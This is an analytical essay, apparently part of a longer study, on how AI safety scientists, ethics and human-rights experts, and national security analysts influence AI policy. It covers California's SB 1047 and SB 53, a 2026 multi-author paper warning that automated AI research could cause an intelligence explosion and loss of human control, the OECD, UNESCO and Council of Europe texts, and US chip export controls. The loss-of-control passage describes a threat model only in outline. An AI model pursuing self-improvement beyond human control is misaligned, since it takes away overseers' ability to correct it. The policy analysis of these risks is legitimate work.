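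Waiting can be sensible even for a leader who takes the alarm seriously. Suppose the leader gives the alarmed camp's view a weight of 0.20, further research will show which camp is right, and only a tenth of the risk falls before then. The expected loss is 10 from restraint now and 13.6 from never acting. Waiting leads to a loss of 2 if the sceptics are right. If the alarmed camp is right, it leads to a loss of 6 from accidents during the delay and another 10 from restraint afterwards. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 4.8.

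The result of this calculation reverses if slightly more than half of the risk falls before the research is finished. Disagreement about timing therefore matters more than it first appears to. LeCun's view that today's methods will not lead to dangerous AI also implies that governments have time to wait for better evidence, but if Hinton is right about timing, that evidence may come too late.

### Dissent and support for policy

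Most of the evidence that scientific dissent weakens support for policy comes from studies of citizens' views on environmental issues. Ding and colleagues (2011) surveyed Americans and found that those who believed climate scientists disagreed were less certain that warming was happening and less supportive of action. But people who dislike climate policy may prefer to believe that scientists disagree. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) avoided this problem by running an experiment that varied what Americans read about scientists' agreement on an environmental issue. They found that even modest dissent reduced support for regulation.

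Officials may respond differently, since they have staff who can question both sides. When Lee (2022) presented state and local policymakers in the United States with established expert findings, they moved towards the evidence even when it did not suit their party. But Lee did not test what officials do when eminent experts contradict each other. Case studies remain the better guide to that, and Dunlop's is discouraging because it describes European and American authorities each using their own experts on growth hormones.

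### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that put the dispute among AI scientists to a practical test. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or comparable harm.

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to state leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Marcus also supported it, despite his doubts about the technology. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who helped start the modern boom in AI, wrote in *Fortune* that it would harm universities and developers who share their models openly. LeCun and Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, also opposed it. Several of these scientists had commercial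 ties. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill, and Li had founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill.

Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, although legislators had heard from scientists on each side. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not claim that scientists were too divided for him to decide.

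Industry opposition seems to explain the veto better than scientific disagreement does. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and two weeks earlier he had told a technology conference that he feared a chilling effect on developers. The dissenting scientists still mattered because they gave him respectable technical reasons for a decision that also suited the companies. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar would help design an alternative, a group that did not include Hinton or Bengio.

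A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. LeCun and Hinton still disagreed, but the new law required much less of companies, and Anthropic endorsed it. This supports the explanation based on cost, though not conclusively. Li's group had by then published a report recommending greater transparency, so a narrower agreement among experts coincided with the less costly law.

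### The paper by 22 authors

In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined senior scientists from AI companies in warning about AI that improves itself. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), examines whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They believe AI systems will probably automate most AI research within a few years and that full automation could lead to a loss of human control.

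The main calculation concerns the "returns to research effort", or *r*. Better AI systems amount to a larger research workforce, but each discovery is harder to make than the last. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1. Existing studies give central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. On the average figures, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

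The uncertainty around these estimates is large:

| Area of AI research | 90 percent interval for *r* |
|---|---|
| A | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| B | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| C | 1.07 to 3.21 |

In two of the three areas, the interval includes values at which progress would fade. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that *r* may be too high because past software gains came while companies were rapidly adding computing power. They consider the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process. Still, the paper makes a conditional forecast that further measurements could count against, as the 1986 ozone assessment did and the Singapore reports did not. Its conclusion is weaker than the ozone assessment's, because Chan and colleagues say only that an intelligence explosion is possible.

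The list of authors is better evidence of convergence than another statement by safety organisations. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so it is harder for an official to dismiss the danger as an outsider's fantasy. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures do not commit their employers.

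Much of the disagreement described above lies outside the paper. LeCun, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor did not write it, though it cites work by Kapoor and Narayanan on the unreliability of AI agents as evidence of present weaknesses. A small poll also suggests that many researchers doubt current methods. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and 52 percent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Yet nearly two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

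The 22 authors agree most firmly that governments need to see what is happening inside the companies. They want policymakers to consider compulsory reporting on how much research AI systems perform and how fast the systems are improving. They are more tentative about restraint. They suggest that governments consider limits on how quickly capabilities may grow and prepare ways to verify an international agreement, but they do not say what limit to set or when to impose it. None of them lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution, so the paper shows convergence among scientists in the West but not whether advisers in Beijing would accept the same forecast.

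## How did ethics and human rights experts shape the first international AI agreements?

Specialists in ethics and human rights helped governments write three international texts on AI while AI safety researchers were still debating what to ask of governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, completed a treaty in 2024. Only the treaty can bind a state, and it is not yet in force.

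### The OECD and a definition of AI

The OECD formed its first group of AI experts in 2018. Of the 55 members on the OECD's list, 33 represented governments or the European Commission, although some of these were professors. Business had four seats, trade unions and civil society had two each, and an internet technical body had one. The other 13 members were invited experts, including researchers from Harvard and MIT, Verity Harding of DeepMind, and Jack Clark, who was then policy director at OpenAI and was later one of the 22 authors who warned about self-improving AI. The chair, Wonki Min, was a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the OECD's committee on digital policy, so he helped write advice to his own committee.

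The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. One subgroup worked on what AI is and another on the life cycle of an AI system. The OECD says the group's proposal "formed the basis" for the principles that governments adopted in May 2019. Five of these set out values, such as transparency and accountability, and five recommend national policies, such as investing in research.

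The experts defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. They then explained that it does this by perceiving an environment, turning what it perceives into a model, and using the model to work out options. Governments kept the definition but dropped the explanation, which shortened the text with no loss to anyone.

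In June 2019 the G20 endorsed principles drawn almost word for word from the OECD's. The G20 includes Russia, which had two members in the expert group, and China, which had none. The OECD revised its definition of AI in 2023, and the Council of Europe used the revised version in its treaty. This is good evidence that the experts influenced the vocabulary of later agreements, though sharing a definition does not commit a government to act.

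### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO asked a smaller and more independent group to write the first draft. Its director-general appointed 24 experts in 2020, led by the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem. They consulted the public that summer and finished their draft in September. Government representatives negotiated the text in the spring of 2021, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence that November. The United States was not among them, because it had left the organisation at the end of 2018.

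Governments kept the experts' four values but changed "living in harmony and peace" to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Chinese leaders had used "harmony" as a slogan for social order, though the idea also appears in African philosophy. Whatever the reason for the change, governments replaced an unfamiliar term with one resembling the language of the development goals that all UN members had adopted in 2015.

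The Recommendation also rejects the use of AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China adopted the text along with all other UNESCO member states but kept its surveillance systems. Governments could accept this strong wording more easily because a UNESCO recommendation is not binding.

### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) in 2019. Member states made its formal decisions, but observer governments, academics, companies and civil society groups could speak and join working groups. In 2020 CAHAI recommended a binding treaty, which a successor committee, the CAI, negotiated. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, concludes from interviews that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks.

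Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry took part in the CAI's plenary meetings, but governments kept them out of the drafting group. The governments also classified the group's documents, so campaigners could not ask their own members for comments. Officials told Hoxtell that positions had been leaking and that a states-only group would be quicker and more candid. The campaigners still obtained some changes, including a requirement in Article 16 to assess the impact of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

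The largest change to the experts' proposal concerned private companies. In December 2021, CAHAI proposed rules for AI used by "all types of organisations, including public and private actors alike", according to the Council of Europe document. The final treaty applies its rules directly only to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI, but may do so by applying the treaty's rules or by taking other measures.

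The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out. American negotiators would accept only a treaty that left companies out unless a state opted in, and Canada, Japan and Britain supported them. The Biden administration could direct federal agencies by executive order, but it needed Congress to regulate companies. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the treaty treated public and private actors unequally.

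*The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI* notes that CAHAI's proposal already left out national security and military uses, and reports objections from civil society groups. During the negotiations, the United States argued for including national security. Its officials wanted governments that respect human rights to set an example, and they thought including it would keep countries such as China from joining without accepting real limits. EU governments had not given the Commission a mandate to agree, and the treaty exempts national security.

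By October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, dates that ratification to 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. It takes effect about three months after meeting that threshold, so it cannot take effect in 2026.

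Signing has some legal effect, since the law of treaties bars signatories from defeating a treaty's object and purpose while they decide whether to ratify it. The treaty has a binding form, but for now it mainly lets governments show support for human rights. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law". Ratification can require new laws and a vote in parliament. It would also create a conference of the parties, which could interpret the treaty and monitor how governments carry it out.

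### Red lines in Brussels

Campaigners at the Council of Europe complained that they were excluded from the drafting. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, but he objected to its composition. The Commission appointed the group's 52 members in 2018 to write ethics guidelines. They included employees of Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch, and by Metzinger's count only four ethicists.

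Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning researcher at the retailer Zalando, had the task of drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. They proposed including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger's article in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines list these uses as examples of "critical concerns". Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", meaning that companies sponsor ethical debate to delay or replace regulation.

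Metzinger himself nonetheless thought the guidelines were the best in the world at the time. Defenders of mixed groups can also argue that companies know how their systems work and are more likely to follow guidelines they helped to write. Bergmann's part in drafting the red lines shows that a job in industry does not determine a person's views.

Later events also weakened the criticism that the guidelines would replace law. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some forms of social scoring. However, the Act does not cover military AI, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons, the other red line. Metzinger's account shows that the group softened its language under pressure, but not whether companies managed to delay regulation or other members simply disagreed with him.

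### Were these experts an epistemic community?

Ethics and human rights specialists share many causal beliefs, as well as values such as equality, dignity and accountability. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a field that traces harm to AI systems that reproduce and spread historical inequities. The remedies therefore include improving institutions as well as software.

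Ethics and human rights experts judge claims differently depending on their profession. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women up to about 35 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. Other researchers can repeat the measurement to check whether it is wrong. A human rights lawyer asks whether a practice is compatible with treaties and court rulings. No measurement could refute the right to equal treatment, so Haas's expectation that experts will withdraw when anomalies undermine their beliefs hardly applies to the lawyer's part of the argument.

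The official committees were further from Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Governments chose most members of the OECD group and made the decisions in CAHAI, and many of those who attended represented ministries. The best candidates are the academic lawyers, bias researchers and specialist campaigners who wanted binding rules, impact assessments and some outright bans. At the Council of Europe, they had much less access than the officials who rewrote their proposals. They supplied many of the ideas, but the agreements are weak evidence that they changed what governments wanted.

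### Familiar law or low cost?

Two things might explain why ethics experts succeeded in obtaining written agreements. One is that their proposals used concepts governments already accepted, such as privacy and non-discrimination, and institutions such as the Council of Europe already existed to apply them. Safety researchers had no comparable body of law on loss of control. The other is that the ethics texts required little of powerful states.

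The first explanation accounts well for the wording. UNESCO's negotiators moved towards language from an earlier UN agreement, and the Council of Europe treaty applies existing human rights to AI rather than creating new ones. A government that already has courts and data protection officials knows roughly what it is agreeing to. Stoyanova likewise argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty makes sense only in the context of the organisation that produced it.

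Governments avoided firm commitments where AI rules would have restrained companies or security agencies. They rejected mass surveillance in UNESCO's non-binding text but exempted national security from a treaty that would bind them. If a good fit with existing law had been enough for a provision to survive, governments should have accepted rules in both areas, because the European Convention on Human Rights already requires states to protect people from some abuses by private parties and has no general exemption for national security.

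The remaining obligations required little change from the most powerful participants. EU officials knew that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty. American officials accepted rules for companies working on behalf of public agencies because existing policy already covered them. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and IBM joined the negotiations, but Hoxtell reports that business representatives said little once they saw the treaty would impose no new duties on them directly. Their attendance fell considerably after negotiators released a consolidated draft in July 2023.

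In the earlier illustration, reducing the burden of an agreement from 10 to 1 would lower the accident probability at which signing becomes worthwhile from 0.05 to 0.005. Governments can then sign without deciding how dangerous AI is, a question safety experts would have to settle before asking for a burdensome pause. Existing law helped partly by reducing the burden, so the two explanations overlap, but the burden better explains what governments refused to promise.

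Timing may have helped too. The OECD experts worked before ChatGPT, when governments had fewer fixed positions and companies had less to lose. By the time serious negotiations on the treaty began in 2023, the commercial race had started. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* argues that the concessions on companies and national security make a binding UN treaty look unlikely.

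There is little evidence on whether governments comply with the OECD's AI principles. Hoxtell counts all 38 OECD members, ten other countries and the EU as adherents, but adherence is a statement of support. In 2021 the OECD published a report on how governments were carrying out the five policy recommendations. Such a report can show that a country has funded research or written a strategy, but not whether its AI systems treat people fairly. The OECD has also documented more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, most of them non-binding, but governments might have adopted many of these without the principles.

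UNESCO relies largely on governments to report on themselves. The Council of Europe treaty is not yet in force, so nobody can measure compliance with it. Officials have begun to prepare, however, and in June 2025 about 100 people from 30 countries trained in the Council's voluntary method for assessing how AI affects human rights.

The few declarations governments have made about companies suggest how uneven compliance could be. When Norway signed, it said it would apply the treaty's principles to private actors. The EU will apply them through the AI Act, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures" without saying what those would be.

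### How far apart are ethics and safety?

The ethics specialists who influenced these texts mostly work separately from the safety researchers discussed earlier. Roytburg and Miller measured this separation by studying who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5 percent of the selected papers matched keywords from both the safety list and the ethics list.

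Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations between authors of the same type. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, but this figure seems to leave out authors who work in both. They classify 51 percent of authors with at least two papers as mixed, and their separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) combine to give exactly 83.1 percent if collaborations with mixed authors are excluded. If the remaining specialists chose partners at random, about half of their collaborations would still be within one field. The separation is therefore real, but it describes fewer than half of authors with at least two papers.

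Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting the two fields. They shuffled the authors' labels while keeping the network unchanged to see what chance would produce.

| Measure | Actual network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
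| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a fragile group of brokers. The first two rows give only modest support for this, because the network would depend on a few prolific authors almost as much if the labels were random. The last row is better evidence of separation. Co-authorship data also leave out researchers who read and use work from the other field without writing a paper with anyone in it.

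Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety each have an argument for ignoring the other field. Many ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers answer that demands for justice are too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller propose joint work that would test both objections. A shared benchmark could require a model to resist attempts to make it misbehave and to treat different groups fairly. Safety researchers' methods for examining the inside of a model could help auditors find the source of a bias, and ethics researchers' methods for consulting the public could help decide which values a model should follow. Roytburg and Miller also want conferences to hold joint sessions with reviewers from both fields.

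They argue that the split leaves governments with incomplete advice, and they say that UNESCO neglected catastrophic risk while the first *International AI Safety Report* neglected bias. The claim about the report is overstated, because it has a section on bias. The Council of Europe treaty is a better example of what the two fields may have lost. Campaigners wanted obligations to cover research and development, but the treaty exempts systems that developers have not yet made available, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Safety researchers have their own reason to want rules at that stage, since a dangerous system might cause harm inside a company before its release.

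A joint campaign might still have failed, because governments feared that rules on research would stifle innovation, and the United States had domestic reasons for resisting rules on companies. The split probably does more damage when officials want a reason not to act. An official who doubts the danger of extinction can cite ethics researchers who call it a distraction, and one who dislikes rules on bias can cite engineers who call them unworkable.

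## How do national security analysts persuade governments that AI is a strategic competition?

A government deciding whether to restrain AI will also hear from national security analysts. They argue that the country with the best AI will have the strongest economy and armed forces, so restraint is dangerous unless rivals accept it too. In 2021 several of these analysts moved from American research institutes into the White House, and the next year the United States cut China off from the most advanced AI chips.

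### The analysts and their access

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the defence authorisation act for 2019, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* describes how its 15 members warned in March 2021 that American technological dominance, and with it the country's economic and military power, was under threat for the first time since the Second World War.

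In a letter introducing NSCAI's *Final Report*, the executive director thanks government agencies for lending staff and thanks members of Congress for working closely with the commission. Some of the people who received its advice had therefore helped to prepare it. Schmidt later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue the work.

Other analysts work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded at Georgetown University in 2019; the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank; and RAND, whose physicists complicated the 1959 test ban talks. They testify to Congress, host officials and take government jobs. Congress also has a permanent commission on economic and security relations with China. It holds about six hearings a year and publishes recommendations, as one of its members explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*.

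People also move from government to think tanks. Daniel Remler led AI policy in a State Department office before he wrote CNAS's June 2026 report on the risks of China's advanced AI.

The analysts support their case by counting chips, factories, researchers, scientific papers and models. In testimony to a House committee on China, for example, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

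### From chokepoints to chip controls

Chip factories depend on machines that very few companies can make. Khan and Flynn (2020) reported in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan controlled more than 90 percent of the market for this equipment. China produced about 2 percent. Only the Dutch company ASML sold the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to mass-produce the most advanced chips.

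Khan and Flynn argued that if the three governments stopped sales of advanced equipment to China, its existing machines would gradually wear out. They estimated that Chinese firms' share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent. When they gave more weight to advanced chips, they estimated that the share would fall from 3 to 0.2 percent.

They proposed letting Chinese companies keep buying the chips themselves for commercial use. Those companies would then have less reason to buy from domestic factories, and the exporting countries could refuse sales to China's army and surveillance agencies. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) again advised governments to "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses".

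That January the Biden administration took office. Jason Matheny, the director of CSET, became a senior White House adviser on technology and national security. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Khan joined the council's staff in April. Chris McGuire, formerly NSCAI's director of research, joined the technology team.

According to a Carnegie Endowment history (2026) that quotes many of the officials involved, McGuire and Chhabra then led the effort to identify chokepoints in the supply chain and the legal means to exploit them. A committee of senior officials approved the strategy by the summer of 2021, and a first plan was ready late that year. The Commerce Department issued the rule on 7 October 2022, and the policy went further than the published reports had recommended.

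| | Khan and Flynn, 2020–21 | NSCAI, 2021 | Policy from October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Deny advanced tools, with the Netherlands and Japan | Presume denial in all three countries | Deny advanced tools, at first without Dutch and Japanese agreement |
| AI chips | Sell for peaceful commercial use | Control particular harmful uses | Block the most advanced chips |
| Aim | Keep China dependent on imports | Stay at least two generations ahead | Keep as large a lead as possible |

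Officials blocked the chips because they believed that AI improves predictably with computing power, and that enough older chips could match newer ones. For example, if each generation of chips were twice as fast as the last, 40,000 chips from two generations ago would match 10,000 new ones. The older chips would use more electricity, but a determined government could pay for it. A two-generation lead would therefore not limit China's total computing power.

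### Influence or agreement?

The best evidence that the analysts changed policy is a dispute inside the Biden administration. Treasury officials thought China would catch up whatever the United States did, and that keeping it dependent on American technology would give Washington more leverage. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was inclined to agree. The technology staff replied that China lacked the expertise to build the equipment it needed, a claim that CSET and NSCAI research supported. Biden sided with the technology staff. Officials on both sides accepted the rivalry with China, so the rivalry alone does not explain the decision.

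The technology staff also held a causal belief that was still unusual, that more computing power would keep producing better AI systems. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby points out that the controls came a month before ChatGPT. People inside the AI companies already shared this belief, but many people outside did not. The National Security Council had informal contacts with those companies.

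But the analysts did not create the policy of holding back China's chip industry. American regulators had a "longstanding" practice of keeping it two generations behind, according to *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* in The Financial Express. By the time Khan and Flynn published their paper, the Dutch government had already declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. The analysts who entered the White House already believed restrictions were necessary, and the administration may have appointed them partly for that reason. Ikenberry thought that choosing experts for their existing views would be enough to defeat a claim of expert influence at Bretton Woods.

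The analysts therefore probably had more effect on the design of the controls than on the decision to compete with China. Even on design, their reports do more to explain the equipment controls than the ban on chips. The ban's supporters developed the case for it largely in secret after joining the government, and the main accounts of that work come from people who took part.

### The Action Plan and Nvidia

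The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, adopted the analysts' main premise. It predicted that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, including ways to check where chips end up, and for new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. It also proposed selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software so they would not depend on China's.

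According to Phenomenal World (2025), Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, persuaded Trump to drop a ban on selling China a less powerful chip by arguing that America would benefit if China relied on American designs. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to the commerce secretary that this was "a strategic misstep". The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes how Huang bypassed the bureaucracy and dealt directly with the president. In December 2025 Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

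Huang's argument sounds like the title of Khan and Flynn's paper, but they wanted to keep China dependent on imported chips by denying it the machines to make its own. Without strict controls on those machines, China could buy American chips while its own industry caught up. The Treasury had made a case similar to Huang's in 2021 and lost. The analysts' research had changed little by 2025, but their opponents had gained better access to the president.

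The dispute continued in 2026. Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, CNAS's *China's AI Rise* (2026) listed whether to restrict China's access to advanced chips among the undecided questions, along with how to regulate Chinese models that anyone can download. By then, Mahmood and others had turned their attention to what he called China's "illicit campaign to acquire American AI capabilities".

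### A community with a national aim

The analysts who designed the controls meet several of Haas's criteria. They share a commitment to American leadership and democratic values, a belief that computing power determines progress in AI, and the policy aim of protecting the American lead. This aim is clearer than that of AI safety researchers.

Security analysts as a whole agree less. *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, warns that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China. A CNAS (2023) commentary argues that American chokepoints will weaken over time, and that foreign firms will replace American suppliers unless their governments adopt similar controls.

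Their tests of validity work for some claims but not others. Khan and Flynn predicted that without extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories would not get beyond chips with 7-nanometre transistors for the foreseeable future. Anyone who takes apart a new Chinese chip can check this prediction. But analysts have no accepted test for how much national power a given number of chips provides. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, critics said export controls had failed, while supporters said they needed tightening.

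Adler's arms control strategists were also a national community, but Moscow had its own reasons to accept their proposal to limit missile defences. Beijing has no comparable reason to accept an American policy of staying as far ahead as possible. An expert community can therefore be influential in one country and still make agreement between countries harder.

### What Chinese texts say

China has its own security analysts, including those at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has ties to the Ministry of State Security. They publish under party supervision, so it is hard to tell whether their articles influence policy or explain it. Official texts are easier to interpret, such as China's 2017 national AI plan, which called AI a new focus of international competition four years before NSCAI's final report.

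Chinese diplomats have been less willing to use the language of competition. In June 2022 the senior diplomat Yang Jiechi told the American national security adviser that China "firmly opposes" defining the relationship by competition, the Carnegie Endowment reports. In its account of Biden and Xi's meeting that November, China accepted that competition always exists but said countries should compete by learning from each other.

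Xi's statements on supply chains are more combative. Pottinger (2023), a former American deputy national security adviser who worked as a journalist in China, quotes a 2020 address in which Xi called for making international production chains more dependent on China. Xi said this would deter foreigners from cutting off supplies. Pottinger thinks Beijing also uses this dependence offensively. Khan and Flynn recommended much the same strategy to the United States in 2020.

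Not all Chinese experts support self-sufficiency. Wei Shaojun, a prominent adviser to the chip industry, warned at a conference in late 2020 that the idea of "All Made in China" was "getting too hot", according to American Affairs.

### Is the race self-fulfilling?

Critics argue that governments create a race by preparing for one. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* predicted that the controls would confirm Beijing's belief that the United States plans to contain China and strengthen China's drive for self-reliance. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says the controls "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to replace American equipment, and that lost sales leave American toolmakers with less to spend on research.

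Another CSIS study, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, used Chinese policy documents to argue that China's ambition to replace foreign equipment began long before the United States expanded its controls. Both claims can be true, because a government may want domestic suppliers for years, but its factories have a stronger reason to buy from them when foreign suppliers become unreliable. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra dates the turning point to American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei during Trump's first term. That date helps to clear the 2022 controls of blame, but it also implies that American policy affected China's.

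Research on "imaginaries", the shared pictures of the future that guide policy, broadens this criticism. *The Stories We Govern By* compares texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which emphasises present injustice. It concludes that all three make the future seem more fixed than it is. The comparison does not include security analysts, though people who want faster development often cite competition with other countries. The study also describes research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argue that such stories create a "lock-in", because governments that have invested heavily and made promises then need results. However,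 similar language in policy documents cannot show that these stories caused the spending.

Turobov, Coyle and Harding argue in *Moving beyond competition* that treating AI as a contest with only one winner threatens international stability. They examined 714 documents from the United Nations, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, and recommend cooperation in farming, education, healthcare, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity. The documents show that these organisations have compatible aims, but they are weaker evidence of whether the United States and China would cooperate where either expects a military advantage.

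The criticism of the measures is stronger. In Khan and Flynn's figures, China's share of chipmaking capacity is 15.2 percent or 3 percent, depending on how heavily advanced chips are weighted. An analyst could cite the first figure to show a growing threat or the second to show a secure lead. Production is also a poor measure of use. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues in The Generalist's *The Semiconductor Century* that the spread and adoption of a technology matter more than its capabilities.

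Supporters of competition reply that China would pursue advanced AI anyway, so a country that restrained itself would merely fall behind. The earlier illustration, in which an accident costs a state 200 and mutual restraint costs it 10, shows how this argument works. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival will cheat on an agreement, and that the rival's resulting lead would cost the state 60. The expected cost of restraint rises from 10 to 40, and the accident probability that would justify it rises from 0.05 to 0.20. Scientists who estimate the probability at 0.10 can no longer persuade the government, even if it believes them. If inspections reduced the chance of cheating to 0.05, the expected cost would fall to 13 and the threshold to 0.065, so the same estimate would again be enough. (Allowing for accidents that the cheater might cause would raise both thresholds.)

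### Where security analysts favour cooperation

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and said that no one could yet verify compliance with arms control for military AI. But it wanted the Defense and Energy Departments to develop ways to show other countries that a weapon works as intended without revealing its secrets.

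The commission also wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to ask Russia and China for the same promise. It admitted that no one could verify such promises. Still, a government that trusts its rivals not to automate their nuclear forces has less reason to automate its own. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024. This was already American policy, so the agreement is weak evidence that the commission changed anyone's mind.

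The threat of terrorism gives rival governments another reason to cooperate. NSCAI recommended research on weapons that unauthorised people could not use or reprogram, and it proposed regular talks with China about how unsafe systems might escalate a conflict. Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that NSCAI also thought the United States could compete without ending joint AI research. CNAS (2026) advised American officials to prepare both to compete with China over artificial general intelligence and to cooperate where possible.

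### Safety researchers adopt the language of competition

The fields of AI safety and national security have always overlapped somewhat. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, paid for the founding of CSET, and Flynn had earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, combined the two arguments in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI systems might be able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and then improve very quickly. He wanted the United States to protect its AI secrets from China and stay well ahead, partly so that it could slow down to make the most dangerous systems safe. A country two years ahead could work on safety for six months and stay in front, but two months would be too short a lead for that. However, a lead improves safety only if the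 leader is willing to use it for safety work, and trying to gain one may make the rival hurry.

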